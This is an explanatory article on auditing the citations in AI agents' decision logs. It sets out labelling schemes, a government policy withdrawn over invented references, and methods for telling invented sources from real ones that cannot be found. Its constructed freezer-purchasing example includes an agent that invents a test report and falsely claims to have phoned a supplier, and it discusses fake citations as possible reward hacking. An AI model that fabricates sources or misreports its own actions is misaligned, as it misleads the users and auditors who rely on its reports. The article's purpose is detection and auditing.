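# Fabricated, unverified and grounded citations in AI agents' decision logs

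## What can be checked about a source that an agent cites?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as web search, file reading or email. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines the term more broadly, to include any system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed. An agent usually gives reasons for its choices, often with citations. A citation points from a claim to something offered as evidence for it, such as a web address, a file, a court case, a paper or the result of a tool call. Readers who didn't watch the agent work have to decide how far to trust each citation.

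### How a source reaches the agent

A language model by itself only writes a continuation of the text it receives, which is called its context. Tools let it request actions from other software, as described in *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the format of each tool's arguments. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as the address of a page to fetch. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the updated conversation and writes either another request or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for OpenAI's models. Engineers call the software that runs this loop the agent's harness.

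Two features of this design help anyone who wants to check a citation later. The model never fetches a page itself, so the software that does can keep its own record of what it fetched. The model also has only what the tool returned. If a search tool returned a title and two lines of excerpt, that is all the model had of that source, however long the full document is.

Retrieval-augmented generation puts this loop, or a simpler version of it, to work on answering questions from documents. It runs in four steps:

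1. Software searches a collection, or the web, for passages that match the question.
2. It places the best matches in the model's context.
3. The model writes an answer with those passages in view.
4. Citations tie statements in the answer to particular passages.

Anthropic's *Search results* lets a developer supply the passages an agent cites through a tool call or directly in the user's message. Either way, each citation carries the source and title that the developer supplied. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a citation contains the page's address, its title and a piece of the cited text. An agent on a longer task may search many times, choosing a new query after each batch of results.

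A citation built this way starts from a document that the search has already found, so there is seldom much doubt that the document exists. But a model can also write a reference without retrieving anything. It was trained to continue text that included papers, judgments and bibliographies, and from these it learned the form of a reference: surname, year, plausible title, journal and page numbers. When a prompt calls for a source, the model can write one by the same process that produces any other sentence. The result may be exact for a famous paper, but for an obscure point it may combine a real author and a real journal with a title that nobody ever published, and this looks the same on the page as a correct reference.

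Giving the agent a search tool does not rule this out. The model usually determines when to call a tool, and Anthropic advises that general-knowledge questions don't need one, while questions about current prices or the contents of a private database do. A single list of reasons can therefore mix references from a search with references from training, all in the same format.

### The transcript and the decision log

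To tell fabricated, unverified and grounded citations apart, a checker needs a record of the run. The fullest record is the transcript, which some papers call a trace or trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a format for such records, in which the prompt, the agent's reply, a tool call with its arguments and the completed call are separate events. The tool call and its completion share an identifier, so an auditor can check whether a request has a matching result. A request without one shows only that the agent tried to get a page.

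A decision log is a record of what an agent decided, with the reasons and sources it gave, and the agent may have written part of it. In the prototype described in *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026), an agent reviews a person's behavioural data and decides which bedtime reminders to add, change, keep or remove on a smartphone. After every run, it saves a log with the time of the run, the period of data it examined, the patterns it found, its decision on each reminder and the reasoning behind it. Users can change what goes into the log by editing the agent's instruction file. This is useful for research, but it also means the log contains what someone told the agent to record, which may not be everything that happened.

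It matters whether the harness or the model produced a line. The harness produces a transcript line such as "fetched this address at 14:02, received this text", while the model writes a decision log line such as "reviewed the supplier's safety record". *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a structured record with fields for the agent's reasoning. It acknowledges that the agent fills in those fields itself, so they hold what the agent reports about its reasoning and may be a tidy story made up afterwards. The paper still defends keeping them, comparing them to medical case notes and written legal opinions, which are also self-reported and which auditors rely on. The comparison is fair, but a doctor's notes are worth auditing largely because they can be checked against laboratory results and prescriptions. An agent's log has to be checked against the transcript in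 the same way.

The transcript contains model-written text too, including the agent's messages and visible reasoning. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of work on tracing agents' evidence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the links in a record by origin, using categories that apply to both documents. An instrumented link comes from the harness, such as the fact that a tool call produced a certain output. An inferred link is one that a person or a model assigned afterwards, such as a judgement that a passage backs a claim. A declared link is the agent's own report. A citation that the agent generates is a declared link, which Wang and colleagues rank as the weakest kind. They put a written chain of reasoning in the same class because it is model output, not an observation of the computation behind the answer.

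Even an accurate transcript doesn't establish what happened outside the run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a recorded fetch of a document is much better evidence that the agent consulted it than the agent's own statement, provided that nobody has trimmed or altered the record.

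### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a maintenance agent has replaced a pump, and its decision log contains this entry: "Chose pump B because the maker's 2025 endurance test shows 40,000 hours without failure." Four separate facts about that citation can be checked.

1. **Does the source exist?** Did the maker publish an endurance test of this description in 2025?
2. **Did the agent open it?** Did the relevant part of the test report enter the agent's context, through a recorded tool call, before the agent wrote the sentence?
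3. **Does it support the claim?** Does the report give 40,000 hours, for pump B, with no failures?
4. **Has anyone else confirmed this?** Has someone other than the agent checked these points against a record that the agent does not write?

Checking the first means looking outside the run, in the maker's publications or a library catalogue. The second can be checked in the transcript. The third requires someone to read two texts side by side, and the fourth depends on what other people have done.

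A yes to one of these questions is only weak evidence of a yes to the next. The endurance test may exist even though the agent never opened the report, having only seen its title in search results or produced the reference from training. Or the agent may have opened the report and got it wrong. For example, the 40,000 hours may belong to pump A, or the test on pump B may have stopped at 14,000. The transcript would then show a successful fetch followed by a claim that the report doesn't support. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

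The report may also match the claim in the log exactly even though the agent never opened it, because the agent reproduced the figure correctly from its training data. Wang and colleagues define support as a relation between the content of the evidence and the content of the claim, regardless of whether anyone had access to the source. A checker who finds the 40,000 hours in the report therefore still doesn't know whether the agent opened it.

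The one real dependence among the four is that an agent can't open a document that doesn't exist. But a successful fetch doesn't prove that the agent opened the cited document. The fetch can return an error page, or this year's edition of a report when the log cites last year's, so a checker has to look at what came back as well as whether the call succeeded.

People who check a citation confirm less than they think. A colleague who clicks the link, sees the maker's logo over the words "endurance test" and closes the page has confirmed that the source exists, but not that the figure is right. The colleague also can't tell from the page whether the agent ever opened it. A note that somebody "verified" a citation is of little use without a record of what they confirmed.

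A person can do all of this checking for a handful of citations, but auditors use software for thousands. A short program can search a transcript for a fetch of a given address. It is harder to write rules for whether a passage supports a claim, so many evaluators use a model judge, a language model that grades citations or whole transcripts. Anthropic says such graders scale and can handle free-form text, but they can return different verdicts on the same material, cost more than a program, and need calibration against human graders. A judge's verdict is what Wang and colleagues call an inferred link, so it is another opinion about the evidence and can be wrong.

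A claim is grounded if its source exists, the agent opened the relevant passage before making the claim, and the passage supports it. Auditors use other categories, such as "fabricated" and "unsupported", for other combinations of results from these checks. When the evidence is inconclusive, the honest entry is "unverified".

A grounded claim can still be false. The maker may have run its endurance test badly, or printed 40,000 where the engineers wrote 4,000, and an agent that reads the source correctly will still pass on the false figure. For this reason, Anthropic's advice on testing research agents lists a groundedness check, which compares claims with the retrieved sources, separately from a source-quality check, which assesses whether those sources are authoritative. A bad citation, in turn, removes a reason to believe a claim without showing that the claim is false. Pump B may well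 run for 40,000 hours even if no such test ever took place.

### A government policy with invented references

These checks matter because readers take a reference list as a sign that someone has consulted the sources, and they pass the document on without redoing the work. On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment, with plans for a National AI Commission and an AI Ethics Board, as Peyton (2026) reported for Reuters in *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. The Cabinet had already approved it. The news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals in its reference list were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb (2026), and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) says at least 10% of the academic references were invented. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April,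 after his department's internal inquiry confirmed that the list contained fictitious sources. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews, quotes him as saying "the most plausible explanation" is that the drafters included AI-generated citations without proper verification. The inquiry's finding establishes that sources were fictitious, but his account of how they got there is an inference. The draft failed on the first of the four questions, whether the source exists, which is usually the easiest to check, and nobody involved in approving the draft seems to have checked it. Finding out whether the real references support the policy's claims would require reading each one, and a printed reference list can't show whether anyone opened them during the drafting.

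## Which categories separate invented, unconfirmed and well-founded citations?

The word "fictitious" was enough to describe the invented references in South Africa's draft policy, but an agent's log usually contains a mix of invented reports, pages that the agent read properly and real papers that it never opened. Researchers have proposed many sets of labels for sorting these citations. They developed the older sets for systems that received their sources from someone else, so those sets have no label for a source that the system never opened.

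### Labels from summarisation, question answering and law

Researchers in automatic summarisation used the word "hallucination" before chatbots became common. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles. They called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article, and they classified the unsupported parts as intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article had named him as a candidate's likely rival for mayor of London. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the article doesn't contain, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician called Zac.

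Some additions are true. One system correctly dated the election to 2016, a year the article didn't mention, and Maynez and colleagues called this a factual hallucination. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but the exceptions show that a claim can be missing from the source without being false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) keeps the term and notes that true additions could improve a summary. The researchers in this work supplied a single source for each summary, so they didn't need to check whether the source existed or whether the system had received it.

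Because chatbots often answer without a source document, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) separates factuality from faithfulness. A factuality hallucination disagrees with the real world or can't be checked against it, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or contradicts itself. Factuality hallucinations include "factual fabrication", which covers statements that are "entirely non-existent or cannot be verified using available sources". The survey's example is a chatbot's claim that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". Grouping non-existent and unverifiable things together does little harm in that example, but it does with citations, because a report behind a login gets the same label as a report that nobody wrote.

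In *RAGTruth*, a study of retrieval-augmented generation, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models that had been given passages, news articles or business records. Annotators marked text that conflicted with the material or had no basis in it, and graded each case as evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the model gave the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures as 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy, while the passage gave 24 to 30. Baseless additions were more common than conflicts. A true statement, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards, still counted as a hallucination if it was missing from the material, but annotators gave these cases an extra mark so that other researchers could apply a looser standard. This strict test of support did not need to check whether a model had access to its sources, because the experimenters put the material into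 every prompt.

Citations became the object of study in law. Magesh and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and graded each answer first as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then sorted the correct answers by their citations. Take the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

- With a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, the answer is **grounded**.
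- With a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is **misgrounded**.
- With no citation, it is **ungrounded**.

They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations but classed ungrounded answers only as incomplete, because an answer without a citation contains no false statement about a source.

The "misgrounded" label is needed because a citation can lead to a real document that doesn't support the claim. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and its links led to real documents. By that standard, Magesh and colleagues observe, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would count as hallucination-free. When they asked the LexisNexis tool for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case in which another judge had written the opinion.

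The scheme still has gaps for anyone auditing an agent. It doesn't label citations in incorrect answers, and it has no separate label for a case that doesn't exist. It would also give the same "grounded" label to a tool that had retrieved and read *Obergefell* and to one that reproduced the famous name from training.

### Labels in recent schemes

Several schemes from 2026 focus on whether the cited work exists and add a label for uncertain cases. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) checked 40,840 model-written citations against public databases of papers and court cases. The first pass labelled 8,860 of them REAL, 17,504 FABRICATED and 14,476 UNVERIFIABLE. A real work cited with the wrong year or venue counts as REAL, because the citation still identifies the work. A real title paired with another work's authors counts as FABRICATED, because no work has that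 title and those authors. A US case with no match in CourtListener, the legal database, counts as UNVERIFIABLE, because academic indexes don't cover case law and so its absence from them doesn't show whether it exists.

A model judge with web search then re-examined every citation that the databases had not confirmed. If the judge couldn't settle a citation either, it returned UNVERIFIABLE and the database label stood, so the citation could still finish as FABRICATED. Naboulsi had also planned a MISGROUNDED label for real works that don't support the claim, but no citation received it. That is hard to believe, because Naboulsi reports that the judge tended to settle legal citations quickly by confirming that a case of that name existed, which suggests that it seldom compared the case with the claim.

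Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, grade a bibliography entry field by field, with software called CiteTracer that compares each field with outside records. Their 12 codes fall into three classes:

- **Real** covers exact matches (R1), harmless formatting differences (R2) and author lists shortened with "et al." (R3).
- **Potential** covers name variants such as "Kate" for "Katherine" (P1), non-academic sources (P2), and minor details, such as page numbers, that no public index records (P3).
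- **Hallucinated** covers an error in the title (H1), authors (H2), venue (H3), year (H4) or identifier (H5), and minor details that an index contradicts (H6).

The distinction between P3 and H6 is well defined. Page numbers that nobody has recorded are only Potential, and they become Hallucinated when a record shows different ones. However, the Hallucinated class is much too broad for an audit that looks for invented citations. It includes a date that is one year off, under H4, although Naboulsi would call the same citation REAL. A wholly invented paper has no code of its own, so it receives several. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the fabrications that CiteTracer caught averaged 2.24 codes each. Blog posts, code repositories and forum threads go to P2 because of their source type, before anyone looks for them. An agent that shops or plans travel cites little else, so most of its log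 would fall into a single class.

Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that fills in missing product details for the delivery company DoorDash. One agent proposes a value, such as a battery type, and quotes evidence for it. A second agent judges the value and gives one of four verdicts:

- **PASS** means that the evidence supports the value for this exact product.
- **FAIL** means that the evidence contradicts the value or doesn't support it.
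- **UNVERIFIED** means that nothing contradicts the value, but nothing directly confirms it for this product.
- **UNCERTAIN** means that the evidence is ambiguous or that sources disagree.

An early version of the judge had only two verdicts, PASS and FAIL. In 87.8% of its disagreements with human reviewers, it had failed a correct value. The designers then split the failures into three categories, and they now instruct the judge that FAIL "requires positive evidence that the claim is wrong or fabricated".

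The new labels are careful, but they are used less carefully. The system writes UNVERIFIED values to the catalogue on the same terms as PASS values, provided the proposing agent reported enough confidence. Kumar and colleagues also count both in a "judge-supported rate", which reached 97.4% for electronics and home-improvement goods, so readers can't tell from that figure how many values had been confirmed. They warn that wrong allergen information can have especially serious consequences, yet the published rule for writing values to the catalogue makes no exception for allergens. They keep the verdict separate from the rule for acting on it, so a shop could tighten the rule without relabelling anything.

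None of these schemes has a label for whether the agent opened the source. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, comes closer by classifying each claim according to how the agent could know it. The six classes adapt categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy:

- **Direct tool output**: "Alice sent you 3 emails", after an email search that returned three.
- **Inference**: "Alice seems worried about the deadline", from the wording of those emails.
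- **Analogy or comparison**: a claim that likens one thing to another, which holds only if the comparison is valid.
- **Outside source**: "according to Reuters", which requires that the agent fetched a Reuters page.
- **Absence**: "no emails matched", which requires an empty search result.
- **Ungrounded**: a claim with no tool evidence behind it.

Software can check several of these classes against signed records of the agent's tool calls. For an outside source, though, this check shows only that the agent fetched the page, not that the page supports the claim. The meaning of "ungrounded" also differs between papers. Magesh and colleagues call an answer ungrounded if it has no citation, while Basu calls a claim ungrounded if it has no tool evidence, whether or not a reference follows it. An ungrounded claim in either sense can still be true, and 71.2% of the ungrounded claims in Basu's tests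 were correct.

| Scheme | Labels | Does a label show that the source exists? | That the agent opened it? | That it supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Grounded, misgrounded, ungrounded | Not separately | No | Yes, for correct answers |
| Naboulsi | REAL, FABRICATED, UNVERIFIABLE | Yes | No | Planned, but the label stayed empty |
| Li and colleagues | Real, Potential, Hallucinated | Yes, field by field | No | No |
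| Kumar and colleagues | PASS, FAIL, UNVERIFIED, UNCERTAIN | Not separately | No | Yes |
| Basu | Six classes by source of knowledge | Not separately | Yes, for outside sources | In part |

### One word for different faults

The label "fabricated" causes the most confusion. When Basu's software has no record of an agent's tool calls, it fetches every cited page again. It flags the citation as fabricated if the page doesn't exist, was never accessible or "returns different content than claimed". If an agent quoted a price correctly and the shop later changed it, the software would flag the citation as fabricated, just as it would if the agent had misread a real page. In Basu's benchmark, however, "source fabrication" means citing an address that the agent never fetched, even if the page is real and supports the claim.

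Other papers use similar words for different faults. *Wayfinder* (2026) describes an agent memory that keeps a cited document only if its identifier appears in a tool's output, and treats this as a filter for "hallucinated documents". *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses "fabrication" for a claim that nothing in the recorded run supports, and "misattribution" for a cited document that doesn't back the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) applies "phantom citation" to an address on a government site that had since shut down, though it acknowledges that the site's decay was to blame, not the model.

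The same citation can fall into different categories depending on the scheme. Suppose an agent writes a flawless reference to a real journal article, including its web address, entirely from training. Naboulsi would call it REAL, and Li and colleagues would give it R1, their best code. Basu's benchmark would count it as a source fabrication, and Wayfinder would discard it as hallucinated. Someone who reads that an agent "fabricated 12% of its citations" therefore needs to know which definition was used.

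Even researchers who apply the word "fabricated" only to bibliographies use it for different degrees of error. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports how Ansari sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Two thirds were total fabrications, but 27% had only some details corrupted. A reader can often trace a citation with one corrupted detail to the intended paper.

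### Four facts, recorded separately

Most of these collisions disappear if the auditor records the facts before choosing a word. There are precedents for this. Wang and colleagues' survey defines CITED and SUPPORTED as different properties. CITED means the agent asserted a link between source and claim, and SUPPORTED means an annotator or judge ruled on it. They point out that without this distinction, an agent's assertion and a checked judgement look the same in the record. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents with long-term memory, separately recording whether an entry is in the memory, whether the evidence for it meets a set standard, and whether it is an observation, somebody's report or a hypothesis.

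Earlier work has also measured access. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counts a cited link as opened if the system retrieved the page while producing its answer, and reports the share of opened links as a separate measure. Access can't always be recorded as a plain yes or no. Google's Gemini Deep Research exposes no browsing steps, so outsiders can't count what it opened. Another system, QUEST, visits pages through a second model that passes on only selected extracts.

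The table below is a synthesis made for this reference, not a published standard. Each row describes one column of an audit record and corresponds to one of the four questions about the pump citation.

| Fact | Yes | No | Unknown | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | Someone has found an item that matches the citation | Positive evidence shows that there is no such item, such as its absence from the issuer's complete register | Searches failed, or nobody searched | None |
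| **Access** | The relevant passage entered the agent's context through a recorded tool call before it made the claim | A sufficiently complete record shows that this didn't happen | The record is missing or has gaps | *Partial*: the agent received only a title or search excerpt |
| **Support** | The passage backs the claim | A checker has read the source, and it doesn't back the claim | Nobody has been able to read the relevant part | *Not applicable*: the source doesn't exist |
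| **Confirmation** | Someone other than the agent has checked the other three entries against a record that the agent doesn't write | Only the agent's word stands behind them | A note says "verified", but not who checked what | *In part*: the checker settled some entries |

The labels follow from the first three facts, taken in this order:

1. If existence is "no", the citation has a **fabricated source**.
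2. If the source exists and support is "no", the citation is **unsupported**, whether or not the agent opened the source.
3. If existence, access and support are all "yes", the claim is **grounded**.
4. If the source exists and supports the claim, but access is "no" or "partial", the citation is **supported but not accessed**.
5. Every other combination is **unverified**, with a note of which fact is unknown.

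A log entry can have two more labels in addition to its category. It contains a **false access claim** if the agent wrote that it read or did something and the access value is "no". It is **independently confirmed** if the confirmation value is "yes". Confirmation can strengthen a bad result as well as a good one. For example, if a register has no record of the cited report, that confirms the fabrication.

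Auditors need the fourth label for accurate citations that the agent recalled from memory without reading the source. "Grounded" would imply that the agent had read the source, and "fabricated" would imply that the source doesn't exist. "Unverified" would also be wrong, because the auditor knows that the citation is accurate and that it came from memory.

### Why a failed search yields "unverified"

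The table's strictest rule is that existence becomes "no" only on positive evidence. Some researchers instead treat a failed search as sufficient. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a citation as hallucinated if "no authoritative scholarly source can be found" that matches all its essential details. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) applies its REFUTE verdict to a scientific claim when the evidence contradicts it or when a thorough search of the collection finds nothing to substantiate it.

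A search for a cited source can fail because the source is invented or because the index is incomplete. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 citations are invented and that the index covers 80% of the real sources. The auditor finds 720 of the 900 real sources, which leaves 180 real and 100 invented ones, so only 36% of the citations that the auditor can't find are invented. If the index covers 99% of real sources, the figure rises to 92%, and about one in twelve of the citations not found is still real. The figure reaches 100% only when the index is complete. Absence therefore counts as "no" only when the register is complete, and absence from a search engine counts as "unknown".

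Measurements on real citations also suggest that most of those a database can't confirm aren't invented outright. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared the citations its databases couldn't confirm with the nearest entries, and classed 58.3% as probably real papers that had narrowly missed the matching threshold, 31% as corrupted versions of real titles and only 6.0% as outright fabrications. The classes are based on text similarity, not on a person tracking down each paper, so the shares are approximate, but they would have to be badly wrong for "not found" to be a fair substitute for "invented".

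In a legal example from *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), an agent searched for the case "2006 WL 644442" in CourtListener and Google Scholar and found it in neither. The agent concluded that this did not prove the citation was invented, which the paper counts as the correct answer. Li and colleagues warn that a mistaken Hallucinated verdict can damage an author's reputation, and they want a person to check each flagged citation before an editor acts on it.

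Supporters of the opposite rule can reply that whoever cites a source should be able to produce it, which is a reasonable rule for deciding what to accept. A journal may reject a paper whose references nobody can locate, and a buyer may ignore a reason that rests on an untraceable report, without having to say that the source was invented. An auditor can mark the citation "unverified", and the buyer can still refuse to rely on it. DoorDash's system also separates the verdict from the action, but the action it takes is more lenient.

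A more worrying objection is that a careless auditor can label fabricated citations "unverified". Someone who searches for ten seconds and gives up can enter "unverified" forty times and report no fabricated sources. A company auditing its own product has a strong incentive to do this. The label could also encourage agents to cite sources that nobody can check. If developers penalise fabricated sources and ignore unverified ones, an agent does best by citing private conversations and paywalled reports.

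Naboulsi says that UNVERIFIABLE is "not a neutral third category", because it mixes citations that nobody could confirm or refute with citations that the judge failed to reach. In a second check of 6,852 citations, the judge marked 188 as UNVERIFIABLE, and for 45 of those, it wrote that a website had refused access. The true number of access failures may be higher, since a judge can hit a paywall without mentioning it.

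The objection is right about how people will misuse the label, but changing every "unverified" to "fabricated" would accuse people of fabrication whenever an auditor was too lazy to check. It is better to make auditors justify the label. Each "unverified" entry should state which fact is unknown, where the auditor looked and what stopped the search, so that a second auditor can repeat it. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a format for evaluation records that partly does this. It has separate states for an unresolved claim, incomplete evidence, invalid evidence and an error by the evaluator. The last three record that the evaluation failed, not the agent. Its rule that "unknown is not pass" would have kept UNVERIFIED values out of DoorDash's judge-supported rate.

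### A purchasing log with six citations

The following case is constructed. A hospital laboratory asks an agent to choose a freezer for tissue samples. The agent recommends a model and gives six reasons in its decision log:

1. "Holds its temperature within 2 °C, according to test report TR-4471."
2. "Costs €6,200, according to the supplier's price page."
3. "Reaches −80 °C, the storage temperature in the national guideline."
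4. "Has a five-year warranty, according to the maker's warranty page."
5. "Had the lowest failure rate of five models in a trade-journal review."
6. "Can arrive within ten days. I phoned the supplier on 3 March and they confirmed this."

All six look equally reliable in the log. An auditor then gets the testing institute's register of reports, the telephone company's call log and the full transcript from the agent's harness.

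| Citation | Exists | Accessed | Supports | Confirmed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test report | No | No | Not applicable | Yes, by the institute's register | Fabricated source |
| 2. Price page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the transcript and the page | Grounded |
| 3. National guideline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by the transcript and the guideline | Supported but not accessed |
| 4. Warranty page | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by the transcript and the page | Unsupported |
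| 5. Journal review | Yes | Partial | Unknown | In part, for existence and access | Unverified |
| 6. Phone call | No | No | Not applicable | Yes, by the call log | False access claim |

**The test report.** The institute numbers every report it issues and lists them all in its register, so a missing number is positive evidence that the report doesn't exist. If the register left out confidential reports, existence would be "unknown" and the label "unverified". The auditor should also look for similar numbers. If the register contained a report TR-4417 on the same freezer, the most likely explanation would be that two digits were swapped. The source would then exist under a slightly different number, and the auditor would go on to read it.

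The transcript contains the text the agent received from the price page, including the price. The auditor should compare the claim with that text before looking at today's page, because the supplier may have changed the price since.

The agent never searched for the national guideline, but the auditor finds it online and confirms that it specifies −80 °C, so the laboratory can now rely on this reason. The agent had no way of knowing whether the guideline had changed since its training, though. If it had cited a guideline revised last year without searching for it, the citation could have been unsupported. The agent didn't claim in the log to have read the guideline, so there is no false access claim. If it had written "I reviewed the guideline", the auditor would add that label.

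The agent opened the right warranty page before it wrote the entry, but the page lists five years for the compressor and two for everything else. Under Basu's rule for re-fetched pages, the citation would count as fabricated because the page's content differs from the agent's claim. "Unsupported" is a more useful label for the laboratory, because it means that the page is real and somebody should read it again.

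For the journal review, the search tool returned only the article's title and a sentence saying that the reviewers had compared five models. The failure rates are behind a paywall. The agent may have guessed the result or remembered it from training, and the excerpt doesn't show whether it was right. If the auditor buys the article and finds that the freezer did have the lowest failure rate, the auditor changes support to "yes" and the label to "supported but not accessed", because the agent hadn't seen the failure rates when it cited the article.

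The phone call entry cites the agent's own action, so the source's existence and the agent's access to it both depend on whether the call took place. The entry fits the definitions of both a fabricated source and a false access claim. The table uses only the second label because it describes the fault more exactly and using both would count one fault twice. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, classifies such cases as "referential" hallucination, in which an agent refers to an observation or result that appears nowhere in the earlier steps. An auditor can find one only by checking the history of the run. The verdict here holds only if the call log covers every line the agent could have used. If the agent could also place calls through an internet service that the log leaves out, the auditor would have to enter "unknown" for the call and mark the delivery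 promise "unverified".

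## How can an invented source be told from a real one that cannot be found?

The test report in the freezer log was an easy case, because the institute that issues such reports keeps a complete register of them. Most of what agents cite has no such register. Nobody has a list of every web page that ever existed, the big indexes of academic papers have gaps, and the free databases of US court decisions lack many cases that the commercial ones hold. An auditor who searches for one of these sources and finds nothing still has to work out whether the agent invented it.

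The check has the same four steps for web addresses, papers and court cases:

1. **Parse the reference.** Split the text into parts such as title, authors, year and identifier.
2. **Look it up.** Request the web page, or search an index for the title or case number.
3. **Match the fields.** Compare what came back with what the agent wrote.
4. **Interpret a miss.** Decide whether a failed search or a mismatch is evidence of invention.

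An error in any of the first three steps can make a real source look invented.

### Parsing errors that look like inventions

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes how this happened in İlter's own audit. In January 2026, İlter reported that no work could be found for 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models, and took this as evidence of widespread invention. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the audit and withdrew the result. The new count was 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

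The first audit took its text from PDF files, where spaces between words often go missing. Its search pattern for DOIs, the permanent identifiers publishers give to papers, also captured the text that followed them, which turned valid DOIs into invalid ones. Of the 939 citations it classed as phantoms, İlter could trace 731 to entries in the papers' source files. Of those, 652 led to the cited work, and none was fabricated. The first audit also missed most of the fabrications, because nine of the 13 were in papers from which its software had extracted no citations.

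For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files and recorded failed lookups as "not checked" rather than "not found", so a database outage could no longer add to the count of missing papers. An agent's log is usually easier to parse than a PDF, but similar errors can occur, for example when a closing bracket is copied along with a web address. When a source isn't found, the auditor should first check exactly what the software searched for.

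### Web addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), test web addresses in two stages. Their software first requests the page, and the server replies with a status code: 200 if it delivers the page, 404 if the page doesn't exist, 403 if it refuses access, and 429 if it has received too many requests. They call an address "non-resolving" if the server doesn't reply or returns any error code except 403, which publishers' sites often send to any automated visitor.

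The software then looks up each address that does not resolve in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the address is "stale". If it has none, the study calls the address "hallucinated".

Without the archive, the test would count real pages that have since disappeared, a problem known as link rot, as invented. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. They also cite a 2014 study in which more than 70% of the addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the material cited.

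The researchers released a small program, urlhealth, that sorts web addresses into four categories. It is more cautious than the study's main method because it checks the archive only after a 404 error and leaves all other errors unresolved.

| Output | Server's answer | Wayback Machine | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 200 | Not consulted | Some page exists there, though perhaps not the cited one |
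| DEAD | 404 | Has a copy | The page existed, and the saved copy may still be readable |
| LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | 404 | Has no copy | The address is invented, or the page was real and nobody archived it |
| UNKNOWN | Any other error, or no answer | Not consulted | Nothing yet |

Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 of the addresses labeled UNKNOWN. The page loaded for 32%, a paywall or other block on a working site prevented access for 57%, and the link was dead for only 11%.

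The main study used answers that the DRBench benchmark had collected for 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The answers came from two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and eight search-augmented models, which run a single search. The study classed 3–13% of the addresses the ten systems cited as invented and found that 5–18% did not resolve. Most of the systems date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

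| Systems | Addresses | Non-resolving | Judged invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Two Gemini models with search | 4,042 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
| Two Claude models with search | 2,376 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% | 4.8–5.2% |
| Four OpenAI models with search | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% | 0% |

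The counts add up to 23,269 addresses, but the paper's abstract gives 53,090 for the same ten systems. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the benchmark, including the 13 that the study excluded. The percentages don't depend on the larger number, but they are based on less than half as many addresses as the abstract reports.

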